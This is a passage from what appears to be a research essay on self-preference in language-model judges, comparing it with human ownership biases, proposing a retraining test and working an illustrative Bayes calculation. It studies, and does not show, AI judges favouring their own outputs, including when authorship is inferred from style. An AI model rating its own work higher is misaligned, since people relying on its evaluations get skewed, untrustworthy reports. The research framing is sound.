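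Retraining would give stronger evidence. Researchers could train one small model on ordinary text and another on the same text with the passages in which people praise what is theirs removed or reversed. If models learn the label effect from such passages, it should be weaker in the second model, but a preference for predictable text should remain. Testing both models before and after post-training would also show whether the effect comes from the text or from the preferences of the people who rate answers.

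Imitation can't easily explain self-preference when the text is unlabelled. A judge can't repeat what people say about their own work unless it has identified the work as its own, and many of these tests don't name the author. If the judge infers authorship from the style, the imitation account depends on the recognition account being right.

### What a missing counterpart would show

If models have a bias that people lack, some might argue that models and people do not think alike, and that evidence about one is a poor guide to the other. This inference is reasonable in principle, but its strength depends on how well the tests given to models match those given to people.

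Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that models value their own things through the same process as people or through a different one. If the process is shared, a well-matched test should give the human result nine times out of ten. If it is not, the human result might turn up half the time by coincidence. The test then gives the opposite result, as with the selling prices. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a shared process falls to

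(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.17

If the match is poor, so that even a shared process would give the human result only six times out of ten, the same observation lowers the probability only to 0.44. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a surprising result from a badly matched test is weak evidence.

A difference in behaviour alone is also weak evidence against shared cognition, because the same process can produce different behaviour when given different information. People who don't know that a mug is theirs won't overvalue it because they own it, but that doesn't mean they think differently from people who do know. The argument against shared cognition is strongest when models and people behave the same way in comparable tests but the behaviour has different causes.

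Self-preference meets these conditions only in part. Models and people behave similarly when a label or a visible answer identifies something as the judge's own. When nothing does, judges' ratings of text can be compared with a study in which people preferred their own voices, though it isn't known why they did. Researchers haven't settled the cause in models either. Predictability is one of the better-supported explanations, and it has the closest human parallel. Recognition has a parallel too, since people can recognise their own playing. The clearest difference is that the same weights produce both the text and the verdict, but this fact about how a model is built does not show that its preference works differently from a person's taste.

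Few studies allow a direct comparison between people and models. Sun and colleagues, *The human-authorship halo* and *Label Over Logic?* gave both the same task, and people and models agreed in two of the three studies. But all three varied whether the author was a person or an AI, and none told the judges that a text was their own.

There is a good case that the processes differ. If they were shared, it should be hard to shift a model's preference for itself to an invented company with a single sentence, and models should be reluctant to sell what they own. One reply is that people's preferences also follow what they believe is theirs, and that people weren't reluctant to sell an imaginary camera either. Ziano and colleagues also found that people's biases don't always occur together. A mismatch over selling prices is therefore evidence about how models price things, but much weaker evidence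 about whether they judge writing as people do.
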